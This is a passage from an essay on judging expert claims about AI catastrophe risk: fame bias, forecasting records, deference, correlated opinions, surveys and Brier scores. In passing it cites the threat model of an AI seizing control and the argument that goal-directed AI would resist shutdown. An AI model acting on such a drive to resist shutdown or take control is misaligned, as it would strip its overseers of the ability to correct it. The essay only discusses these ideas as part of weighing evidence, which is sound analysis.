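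The model still overstates how strongly fame indicates sound views. If "sound views" means the top tenth in quality, 79% of the top 1% by attention have sound views, or 46% if extremity counts double. These figures assume that the audience responds to soundness itself, but an audience that cannot check the arguments responds to eloquence, polish and an air of authority. Suppose these qualities together have a correlation of 0.3 with soundness, a figure invented for the example, and count as much as extremity in attracting attention. Attention then has a correlation of only 0.21 with soundness, and 23% of the top 1% have sound views. With a starting chance of 10%, that is a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, which is some evidence of soundness but not nearly enough to decide a grant.

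### Famous forecasters

Tetlock had the data to compare experts' prominence with their forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock describe his study in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). In a project that ran for almost 20 years, about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists anonymously made about 28,000 predictions. They typically divided ten points among three outcomes, such as whether a government would gain, keep or lose strength at the next election. The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

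Doctorates and access to secret information made little difference. CNNMoney's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that fame was the only factor that consistently did, and that better-known experts did worse. Gardner and Tetlock themselves stress style of thinking. "Foxes", who drew on many sources and often said "however", forecast better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea everywhere and often called things certain or impossible. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%, according to a review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

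The two accounts fit together if the media prefer hedgehogs. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock found that experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). He thought the influence ran both ways, since overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation, so plenty of famous experts must have been balanced thinkers. It also relates fame to style of argument, not to accuracy. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's review of the book, reports Tetlock's claim that experts in demand were more overconfident than obscure ones, which is narrower than the slogan that famous experts are always wrong.

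The direction of this bias seems more likely to carry over to AI risk than its size. Editors who prefer confident guests on the Middle East probably prefer them on AI too. But the questions had clear answers within a few years, and the experts had nothing at stake when they filled in the forms. Neither is true of someone who publicly estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe. Some of the best-known people in AI also owe their fame to technical work rather than to punditry.

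In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said hedgehogs would be over-represented in any list of the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, though their predictions were worse on average. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) explain how both can be true. They argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, and support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang explains that extreme events are so rare that people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a single clue predict them often and are sometimes right.

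In an invented example, a market crashes in five years out of 100. A careful forecaster predicts a crash in two of those 100 years and is right once. A bold one predicts a crash in 30 of them and is right three times. The bold forecaster's predictions have some value, because a crash is twice as likely as usual in the years when he predicts one. But he makes 29 mistakes, 27 of them false alarms and two of them missed crashes, while the careful forecaster makes five. If there are equal numbers of each type and newspapers interview everyone who predicted a crash, three quarters of the people they interview will be bold forecasters.

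The *Wall Street Journal* data covered three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts. Sung Won Sohn was one of the few who foresaw a burst of high inflation, and he credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters in the two previous periods, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. Denrell said in Harvard Business Review's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst record overall.

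Denrell goes further and says that successful bold predictions do not signal competence at all. That depends on how many bold forecasters there are, how often they raise false alarms, and whether extreme outcomes are rare. If events in a field are repeatedly more extreme than the consensus predicted, the people who look extreme may be ahead of the consensus, and some of AI's early enthusiasts would say this of themselves. Still, an applicant who became famous for one startling prediction about AI should get little credit for it until the officer knows what else she predicted.

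### What other researchers cite

Papers can be widely cited even when their results don't hold up, though citations ought to be a better signal than television appearances because the people citing a paper work in the field. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citation counts for 80 papers from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. Three large projects had repeated an experiment from each paper to check its result. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed had on average 153 more citations than the papers that passed, a gap of about 16 a year. Publishing the failures did not close the gap, and only 12% of later citations of the failed papers mentioned the failure.

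Researchers could have recognised which results were doubtful when they cited them. Before the replications, experts in the field bet on which results would hold up, and their predictions were accurate. The papers they expected to fail were also cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, though their data cannot prove it. The attention model would produce the same pattern. If a journal accepts papers whose combined interest and rigour pass some threshold, the most interesting papers it publishes will tend to be the least rigorous, even if interest and rigour are unrelated among submissions.

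This result is limited because each project repeated only one experiment from a paper, and the citation gap was small and statistically insignificant in the psychology project on its own. The papers also reported experiments on people, whereas other researchers who have the code can sometimes rerun a machine learning result in an afternoon, which should catch some errors sooner. Much of the writing on AI catastrophe consists of arguments, which nobody can replicate, so a high citation count there mainly shows that people found the work worth discussing, and they may have cited it to disagree.

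In machine learning, two social media accounts may also influence who gets cited. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly share new papers with a large audience on X, formerly Twitter. Half of the papers they shared had been online for less than a day. The study matched each of more than 8,000 papers to one that neither account had shared, with a similar topic, year, venue, number of authors and author prominence. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki the figures were 31 and 12.

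The two men may be good at spotting papers that would have done well anyway. Weissburg and colleagues found no significant difference between the review scores of shared and unshared papers in the 939 pairs for which they had scores. When they used those scores to correct for hidden differences in quality, the estimated effect of sharing shrank but did not disappear. However, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores for accepted NeurIPS papers and later citations. If scores are such poor predictors of citations, we cannot infer from equal scores that two papers had equal prospects. Early interest in a paper could easily lead both to AK sharing it and to more citations.

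A randomised trial would settle this, because it would pick the papers to share at random. Weissburg and colleagues mention two such trials that found no significant effect of tweets on citations, but those were in other fields, where researchers use X less and no single account has a following like AK's among them. So AK's posts plausibly cause some of the extra citations, but we can't tell from the study how many. The officer should not take 31 citations against 12 as a sign of better work, since reviewers rated the two groups of papers about the same.

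### Who gets heard on AI risk

Different ways of getting attention favour different qualities. Congressional committees favour witnesses with standing. In July 2023 a US Senate subcommittee heard testimony on AI from Bengio, from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Publishers can care less about standing and more about a memorable claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Podcasts favour people who can talk well for hours, but a researcher can be very good at estimating risk without having that skill.

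Reassurance can be as startling as alarm. LeCun's "zero concerns" about extinction made a headline, and so did Bengio's "huge dangers". Editors will find it harder to write a headline about a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%, adds that it could well be ten times higher or lower, and explains which of her assumptions matter most. A producer who wants a debate will look for one guest from each extreme. The public may then think the field consists of two camps, even though many researchers hold views that never air.

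The officer may have the same problem. Estimates of one in two and one in a thousand both attract television coverage, so if he invited applications from people he had heard of, he has probably drawn his shortlist from the two extremes. Plenty of useful work on AI risk gets no such coverage, including writing tests for dangerous abilities, checking whether a safety method still works on a new model, and drafting rules for reporting accidents. The people who do it may have a better sense of the danger than either applicant. The officer therefore has a reason to search more widely, perhaps by asking who did the work behind a famous person's claims. But he has no reason to prefer someone for being unknown, because most unknown people are not overlooked experts.

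None of this shows that an extreme estimate is wrong. If the true chance of catastrophe is very high or very low, the researchers with the soundest views will seem extreme to most audiences, and some of them will deservedly become famous.

### Searching under the streetlight

Whole lines of research can also become popular for the wrong reasons. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argues that this has happened to alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He says most alignment researchers work on easy problems rather than the ones humanity must solve to survive, and he compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

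His main explanation is selection, which doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months' funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it really knows when people cannot check. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He has some small results to show, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work reduces the risk. After enough rounds of this, the field is full of researchers like Bob.

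A second kind of selection works through AI companies. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI but also needs a safety strategy. He consults two clever thinkers, one who believes racing is incompatible with safety and one whose views leave some room for racing. The executive adopts a version of the second thinker's views, which then become the official theory of a powerful company. Wentworth calls the three men Sam, Eliezer and Paul, clearly referring to real people, but he offers no evidence of what any real executive was thinking.

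Wentworth also thinks individual researchers avoid the hard problems. In his account, a newcomer glimpses the hardest part of a problem, has no idea where to start, and turns to something easier within seconds. She justifies the choice later, or never has to because her friends treat her work as useful. Wentworth blames recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He thinks these clubs attract fairly ordinary science students, who lack the technical skill to make progress on the hard problems. He would recruit people at about the level of a physics PhD and keep them mostly separate from the existing field.

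One later reviewer of the post argued on the forum that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because people should work on problems where they can make progress. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of researchers in MATS, a training programme for the field, and that alignment is not unusual in producing mostly poor work, since most fields do. Another reviewer dismissed the talk of flinching as "armchair psychologizing" about opponents. A third found much of the diagnosis insightful but disagreed that researchers must aim directly at the big problem, since curiosity and good taste can also lead to important work. A comment under *The Field of AI Alignment* adds a cause that Wentworth left out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered the theoretical work he favours, more or less declared defeat, and many people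 concluded that the whole approach was doomed.

Wentworth's selection argument seems right, but it supports less than he wants. As he admits, the same process would fill the field with people doing easy things even if the easy things were the right ones. The popularity of a research direction is therefore weak evidence that it matters, and no evidence that it doesn't. To show that alignment researchers are working on the wrong problems, he needs the separate technical arguments that he links to, and many specialists reject those. His argument also leaves the officer without a clear way to tell a researcher who is stuck because the problem is hard from one who is stuck for other reasons, since visible results would mostly show that someone chose an easy problem.

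The post was also competing for attention, and the first reviewer guessed that it got 328 karma (the forum's running total of votes) because it was so provocative.

### What publicity can correct

One advantage of fame is that well-known thinkers attract critics. In an article for Project Syndicate, Tetlock gives a hopeful version of this argument, in which experts compete for the attention of discriminating media, so those with bad records should drop out. But his own findings about overconfident experts suggest that the media are not so discriminating. He also said on WNYC that hedgehogs, the experts who explain events through one big idea, tend to belong to political movements. Other members of a movement have reasons to forgive their mistakes.

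Specialists are harder to impress than television producers. Readers of Wentworth's post knew enough to challenge his facts, which nobody could have done if he had written it in a private notebook. Hinton, LeCun and Yudkowsky have all had determined opponents, so anyone can find the main objections to their arguments in an afternoon. An unknown researcher's argument may contain an elementary error that nobody has pointed out.

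But criticism corrects an error only if people notice the criticism. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's study, most researchers who cited an experiment that had failed to replicate did not mention the failure, even though it was public. Researchers cite a paper significantly less often after a journal retracts it, perhaps because the retraction is attached to the paper, while a failed replication appears somewhere else. Podcast interviews and bestsellers have no retraction procedure, and a claim can keep circulating in them long after specialists have answered it.

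The officer can therefore learn more from a famous applicant's critics than from her number of followers. He can find the best-informed objection to her main claim and see whether she answered it, changed her mind or just repeated herself. If an unknown applicant has no critics yet, the officer can pay two specialists who disagree with her to spend a day looking for flaws in her proposal, which would cost very little compared with the grant.

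## What agreement among experts shows

The foundation officer could also ask what experts in general think about AI catastrophe, which is how most people settle most questions, such as which medicine to take. But experts on AI risk may agree because they have all read the same few people, and different groups of experts give different answers. So even if nine in ten experts sided with one of his two applicants, that might not be a good reason for him to side with her too.

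### The case for following the experts

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of anyone else equally well placed to judge. Lewis imagines two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They look at the same tree and tell each other all their reasons, but Adam still thinks it is 80% likely to be an oak, while Beatrice says 40%. An outsider who knows only this has no reason to favour either of them, so he should say 60%. Over thousands of trees, he would make smaller errors by averaging their estimates than by always siding with one of them.

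Lewis thinks Adam should say 60% as well, since the right answer cannot depend on which of the two he is. If Adam moved back towards 80% because he finds the shape of the leaves so convincing, he would be counting the leaves twice, since they are already the reason he said 80%.

Lewis recommends deferring almost completely to someone who knows much more, just as a person with a sundial who can see an atomic clock should read the clock and ignore the sundial. His practical rule is to find the people best placed to answer a question and believe what they agree on. If they disagree, one should have little confidence in any answer, however persuasive one side seems.

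He is especially critical of people who think they have found a decisive argument. A poll of 38 American economists found them fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage puts low-paid workers out of work, though all of them know the introductory argument that it must. A student who finds that argument conclusive is presumably missing something the economists know. Someone who thinks a single point settles the debate about AI risk should likewise ask whether the specialists on the other side have already heard it. They may not have, since many of the researchers in Field's survey did not know the main arguments.

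Splitting the difference is also harder for the officer than for the outsider with the oak. The ordinary average of one in two and one in a thousand is about 25%. If he instead takes the geometric mean of the odds, as forecasters often do with small probabilities, he gets about 3%. The choice of method hardly matters for Adam and Beatrice, where the results are 60% and 62%, but it changes the officer's answer eightfold. The argument from symmetry doesn't help him choose between the methods.

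### Who counts as an expert

Lewis debated the idea with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2018. Habryka accepted much of the theory but expected that people who applied it naively would struggle to decide who the experts are, keep deferring after they had become experts themselves, and set off chains of people copying each other's views.

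Habryka asked whether we should believe in God because theologians do. Lewis made the example harder by pointing out that philosophers in general tend towards atheism, but philosophers of religion, who have spent the most time on the question, tend towards belief, at least in the United States. Perhaps the arguments persuaded them, or perhaps religious people are more likely to take up the subject. Lewis admitted that a person can choose the expert class to get the answer he wants. The officer could do this without noticing, because machine learning researchers, safety researchers, economists and professional forecasters all have some claim to be the experts on AI catastrophe.

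Habryka and Lewis also disagreed about how much better some experts are than others. Habryka thinks good general methods matter enormously. For most of history, builders worked by trial and error, repeating whatever stayed up. He would trust a physicist who understood forces, but had seen only one building go up, over a builder who had seen many. For the same reason, he might trust a careful friend over an average professor of foreign relations on whether Iraq had chemical weapons. Lewis replied that professors are probably better reasoners than Habryka allowed, and asked how carefully people check the records of the friends they trust. He said that if Habryka's circle was full of exceptional forecasters, they could prove it by taking tests.

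Habryka is surely right that someone can do better than the average expert by studying how each expert reasons. But the officer has two weeks and no training in the subject, so if he tried to pick out the best reasoners, he could easily end up with a worse view than the average expert's. Lewis's argument requires only the weaker claim that the average expert's view is better than the officer's first impression.

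Habryka also worried that deferring to others holds back people who are still learning. He thought a mathematics student who protests that a strange axiom can't be true is more likely to become a great mathematician than one who accepts it because everyone else does. Lewis agreed, and said that a researcher can work from her independent impression (what her own reasoning tells her) and still bet on her all-things-considered view, which also takes account of what other people think. Lewis doubted that many people keep the two separate.

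A listener who can't tell whether experts are giving their own judgement or one they have adjusted after hearing others will count some opinions more than once. Suppose Beatrice puts the probability of some outcome at 40%, then moves to 60% after hearing Adam's estimate of 80%, while Adam doesn't change his. Someone who then averages their two estimates gets 70%, which gives Adam's judgement three times the weight of Beatrice's original one.

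### When another voice adds nothing

To explain the general problem, Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru asserts something, a novice may have some reason to believe it. Hearing it from a follower, or from a thousand followers, gives the novice no further reason, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

Bayes' rule shows why. Once the novice knows that X believes a claim, the further evidence in Y's agreement is the ratio

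P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

If Y follows X blindly, he agrees whether X is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his agreement should not change the novice's confidence in X's view. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, provided that he is no more likely to do so when X is right. Y's agreement adds evidence only if he would sometimes have caught X's mistake. For example, he might have run his own experiment, or started from X's reasons, looked for objections that X had missed, and found that they failed.

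Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of each other. He would not tell a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary biologists just because there were more creationists. He also rejects the suggestion that a novice may assume that experts are independent until learning otherwise, since two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person.

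In *When experts disagree* (2007), the philosopher David Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and offers a qualified defence of counting heads. His main point concerns meta-expertise, the ability to recognise who the experts are. Alves and Posselt, in their overview of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, give his example of sensible people who rely on a particular weather forecaster because they know her record. They may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters, so their trust is evidence that she is worth listening to. Andrew Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate change, because even if most climate scientists relied on the work of a few colleagues, they would know which colleagues to rely on.

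An invented example shows how Goldman and Coady can both be right. A novice who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false hears X assert it. He thinks X is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a bluffer, who is right half the time, so X's word raises his confidence in the claim to 70%. Then he learns that Y follows X in everything. If Y would follow a bluffer as readily as an expert, the novice's confidence should stay at 70%. But if people like Y follow 80% of the experts they meet and only 20% of the bluffers, X is probably an expert, and the novice's confidence should rise to 82%. A second such follower who judged X independently would raise it to 88%. No number of followers could raise it above 90%, because their support is evidence only that X is an expert, and experts are wrong 10% of the time.

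So having many followers can help the officer find a good source, but once he has found it, their agreement gives him no further evidence. Followers help even this much only if they can recognise a good judge of AI catastrophe. Climate scientists can check each other's models against measurements, but someone who defers to a famous name on AI catastrophe may have had no better basis for that choice than the officer has.

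### Agreement without copying

People's judgments can also lack independence when nobody has copied anybody. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines a woman called Dawn who tells the sex of chickens from how they move their heads. Millions of other people go by how the chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When a chicken walks past, Dawn says it is female and the millions say it is male. Each person has looked for themselves, but an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because he is comparing two equally reliable methods.

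Barnett proposes a test that covers both this case and copying. If learning one person's opinion would let you predict another's with certainty, the two opinions together are only as much evidence as one. The officer can apply this test roughly to AI risk. A hundred researchers may each have thought hard about catastrophe and reached the same conclusion through the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown. If that argument has a flaw, they are probably all wrong. The same applies to a hundred sceptics who all rely on the premise that AI systems are only tools.

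Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes experts who decide for themselves from experts who have different perspectives. Wright argues that both kinds of independence make a mistaken consensus less likely because they bring in more varied criticism. The strut-watchers decided for themselves but did not have different perspectives.

### Counting the independent opinions

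Between full independence and perfect copying, a standard formula gives a rough count. If *n* equally accurate experts make estimates, and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. If *r* is 0, twenty experts count as twenty, and if *r* is 1, they count as one. At *r* = 0.5 they count as 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9.

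The formula comes from the variance of an average. Independent errors partly cancel, so the variance of the average is one expert's variance divided by *n*. Correlated errors cancel less, which multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Lewis points out that the average of 100 independent guesses has an error about ten times smaller than a single guess. At a correlation of 0.5, the error would be only 1.4 times smaller.

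Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of experts is worth more than two independent ones. If the officer has asked twenty such experts and asks twenty more from the same circle, the equivalent number of independent experts rises from 1.90 to 1.95. If he instead asks one equally good expert whose errors are unrelated to theirs, and weights the answers properly, it rises to 2.9. He should therefore spend his second week on people from a different tradition.

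Nobody can measure *r* for AI catastrophe, because nobody yet knows how large anyone's error is. The officer can only guess at *r* from whether the experts had the same teachers, read the same forum or work for the same few organisations.

### How a cascade starts

In an information cascade, people sensibly copy earlier opinions, so later opinions add no new evidence. Suppose researchers take turns announcing whether they think a new safety method works. Each has privately run a small test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They can hear the earlier announcements but can't see the tests behind them.

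The first researcher reports what her test showed. The second also reports his own result, even if it conflicts with hers. Suppose both say that the method works, but the third researcher's test suggests that it doesn't. She has two tests in favour and one against, so she says that it works. The fourth researcher knows that she would have said this whatever her test showed, so he ignores her announcement. He is in the same position as she was, so he also says that the method works, even if his own test suggests otherwise. Everyone after him does the same. After twenty announcements, the method appears to have twenty supporters, but the public evidence for it is still only two small tests.

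The first two researchers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. When they disagree, the next pair starts from the same position. In a long line of researchers, the cascade is therefore wrong in 9 of every 58 cases, or about 16%. If 21 researchers had written down their own results before anyone spoke, the majority would have been wrong less than 3% of the time.

Real communities are less rigid than this, since some people publish their tests and a strong enough result can break a cascade. But copying others only partly still wastes information. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* reports an unpublished simulation in which people take turns guessing the weight of a cow, and each guess partly follows the average so far. In the simulation, the more people defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the right answer.

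### How much people copy on AI risk

In October 2022, 91 users of the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey about whose views they followed on when advanced AI would arrive. Each could name up to three people or sources. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report that estimated the arrival date from the amount of computation in the human brain. Both answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them.

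Even this short list contains fewer independent sources than names. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano around the funder Open Philanthropy because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Some respondents who named less famous people may also have been following the same few people indirectly.

The survey is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because anyone could answer and 91 people chose to. It also didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to each source. Many said they relied on themselves, but people on these forums admire independent thinking, so some may have exaggerated their own. It is also unclear how much of an argument someone must check before the conclusion becomes their own. Still, if an officer had asked ten of these people about timelines, several of the answers could easily have come from Cotra's report.

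Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *Dangers of deference*, describes how deference can build up in the same way as fame, because people often choose whom to follow by looking at whom others already follow. Someone who adopts a conclusion without the reasoning behind it can't tell how new evidence should change it. She also has less reason to look for evidence, since she intends to defer anyway, so the group learns less. If the person she follows says things for public relations, she may sincerely adopt a belief that he never held. Funders who act on opinions they took from others also create opportunities for hype and fraud.

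Benson-Tilsen proposes these mechanisms but does not measure them. He agrees that deferring often makes sense, because other people know more than we do about many things. One reader objected that deferring saves a lot of effort and probably makes people more accurate, as long as they defer to mainstream thinkers and not to contrarians. This seems right for medicine, but in AI risk, people disagree about who the mainstream thinkers are.

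One set of interviews suggests that experts disagree more when they report their own reasoning. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by FAR.AI, draws on conversations with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to give their own views rather than defer to others, met more opposition to the standard views than expected, and concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might infer.

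Seven of the 17 experts interviewed accepted to some degree the familiar story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about instability, extreme inequality or the gradual loss of human influence. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. They gave no common answer when asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, though a lack of independent thought was a recurring complaint. These counts are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview.

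Even so, the sample was narrow. Everyone the interviewer approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which many interviewees criticised and whose staff are among the most pessimistic in the field. A broader sample would probably have disagreed even more.

### Whom the pollster asks

Larger surveys include people outside this circle, but their results depend heavily on who is asked. *Big Picture AI Safety* compares three forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. The median was 2047 among 1,714 researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. It was 2031 among 154 users of the forecasting site Metaculus and 2032 among 313 users of the prediction market Manifold. The questions were not identical, so wording may explain some of the gap of about fifteen years.

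Wording can have even larger effects within a single survey. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about the full automation of every occupation, they put the even-chance date at 2116, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

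The questions about catastrophe had a similar problem. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents gave a median 10% chance that this would happen because people failed to control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning lost control probably made a catastrophe easier to picture.

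Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey, objecting that many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who already worry about existential risk. The gap between 5% and 10% gives his complaint some support. But a survey has to mention extinction to find out what people think about it, and a respondent who considers the idea absurd can answer zero. The figures seem reliable enough to show that many AI researchers don't dismiss the danger, but not to distinguish 5% from 10%.

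AI Impacts published another round of its survey in September 2026. Repeated rounds can show whether opinion among published AI researchers is moving, but not whether those researchers are the right people to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute tests this by asking the same questions of specialists and superforecasters, people selected because their short-range forecasts were unusually accurate. In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The institute has since set up a standing panel that also includes both groups. An officer who defers to experts must first decide which group to defer to, and that choice could change his estimate of the risk by a factor of about eight.

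### Why worried people study AI risk

University College London surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers about the benefits and risks of AI. With a random sample of that size, chance alone would rarely move a result by more than about 1.5 percentage points. But this margin doesn't account for why people became AI researchers, or why some of them answered the survey.

Self-selection can greatly inflate agreement among experts. Suppose 1,000 students hear the case for AI catastrophe and 200 find it convincing. If 30% of those 200 go into AI safety, along with 2% of the other 800, the field gains 60 people who were convinced and 16 who were not. A poll of all 76 would find that 79% believe in the danger, although only 20% of the students who heard the argument found it convincing. A poll of 76,000 people recruited in the same way would give the same 79%.

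The same thing can happen in reverse at AI companies. Someone who thinks building advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason to turn down a job building it, and engineers who come to think so later may leave. Those who remain will be less worried about the risk, on average, than the people who considered the job. By Barnett's test, the officer learns little from either group's agreement, because he could have predicted most of it from their choice of career.

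People selected in this way may still be right. Those who join AI safety may be the ones who understood the argument best, and years of study may have given them further reasons for their view. But the officer can't tell whether this is so by counting how many experts agree. He would learn more from how people's views changed after they joined their field. If many safety researchers became less worried as they learned more, or many sceptical engineers became more worried, he would have evidence he couldn't have predicted from their jobs.

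### Money, careers and statements against interest

People also acquire reasons to keep their opinions after they enter a field. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers hire regularly. Even if she is sincere, she has a motive to give strong testimony, because her next job depends on it. Both of the officer's applicants have a similar motive, and so does an engineer who owns shares in an AI company. Academics may also have a stake, if they think talk of extinction draws money and attention away from their own research.

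Lewis warns against using such interests as an excuse to ignore the experts. He asks the critic, "How are you better?" A layperson who distrusts economists because of their politics usually has political views too, and knows less economics. Lewis also notes that bias rarely cuts an expert off from the truth completely. For example, drug companies want to sell drugs, but a drug that works is easier to sell.

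That last point gives less comfort about AI catastrophe, where no trial or disappointed patient will soon expose a biased estimate.

One way round the problem is to look for statements against interest, since people seldom say things that will lose them money or friends unless they believe them. In July 2026 over 1,100 staff of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their salaries, and often the value of their shares, depend on the growth of AI, so they seem to have little to gain from a call to pace it. The letter is also evidence against the view that only outsiders with no experience of these systems worry about them.

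It is still hard to say how far the letter went against the signatories' interests. A slower race could suit a company that is already ahead, and a warning about the power of AI can also advertise it. Some signatories may have joined their companies to work on safety, in which case their worry was predictable. Signing with more than 1,000 colleagues probably reduced the risk to each person, and in some teams not signing may have been more awkward. People can also see who has signed a public letter before they decide, so early signatures can start a cascade of others.

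The officer can also learn little from a signature about how likely the signatory thinks catastrophe is. One employee might sign because she puts the chance at 50%, and another because he puts it at 2% and thinks that is far too high. Both disagree with the officer's sceptical applicant, who says one in a thousand, but the second is much closer to her than to the worried one. To use the letter as evidence about the size of the risk, the officer would need to know what the signatories believed before they took their jobs, what they believe now, and how many of their colleagues read the letter and declined to sign.

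## What a record of past predictions shows

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence a novice could get. They avoid some of the problems with counting experts, because a forecast that comes true counts in a researcher's favour regardless of what she earns or how many colleagues disagreed with her. To use track records, the foundation officer has to find dated predictions by both applicants and score them. The scoring is easier than finding the predictions or deciding what can be inferred from the scores about a catastrophe that nobody has observed.

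### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two forecasters, Nadia and Tom, answer the same four questions about the coming year in AI.

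| Question | Outcome | Nadia | Her squared gap | Tom | His squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model pass a certain maths test? | Yes (1) | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| Will a certain country ban chatbots? | No (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0 |
| Will an AI company report a serious break-in? | Yes (1) | 60% | 0.16 | 0% | 1 |
| Will a certain company withdraw its best model? | No (0) | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0 |
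| **Brier score** | | | **0.075** | | **0.25** |

Tom got three of the four questions exactly right, and Nadia was never certain. But Tom's one confident mistake gave him the same score as someone who says 50% every time.

The score also rewards honesty. If Nadia believes an event has probability *p* but states *q*, her expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is the penalty for misstating her belief. If she thinks the chance is 70% and says so, she can expect a score of 0.21. If she says 100% to sound decisive, she can expect a worse score of 0.30.

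The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is. The best expected score on a coin toss is 0.25, while anybody can get close to 0 on whether the sun will rise. So the officer can't compare one applicant's score on easy questions with the other's score on hard ones. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters, but published scores aren't always comparable, because some studies use Brier's original formula, which doubles the score on yes-or-no questions.

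Forecasting skill exists, and records can reveal it. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a tournament that the US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015 identified people who did much better than the baselines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

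### How many questions a ranking takes

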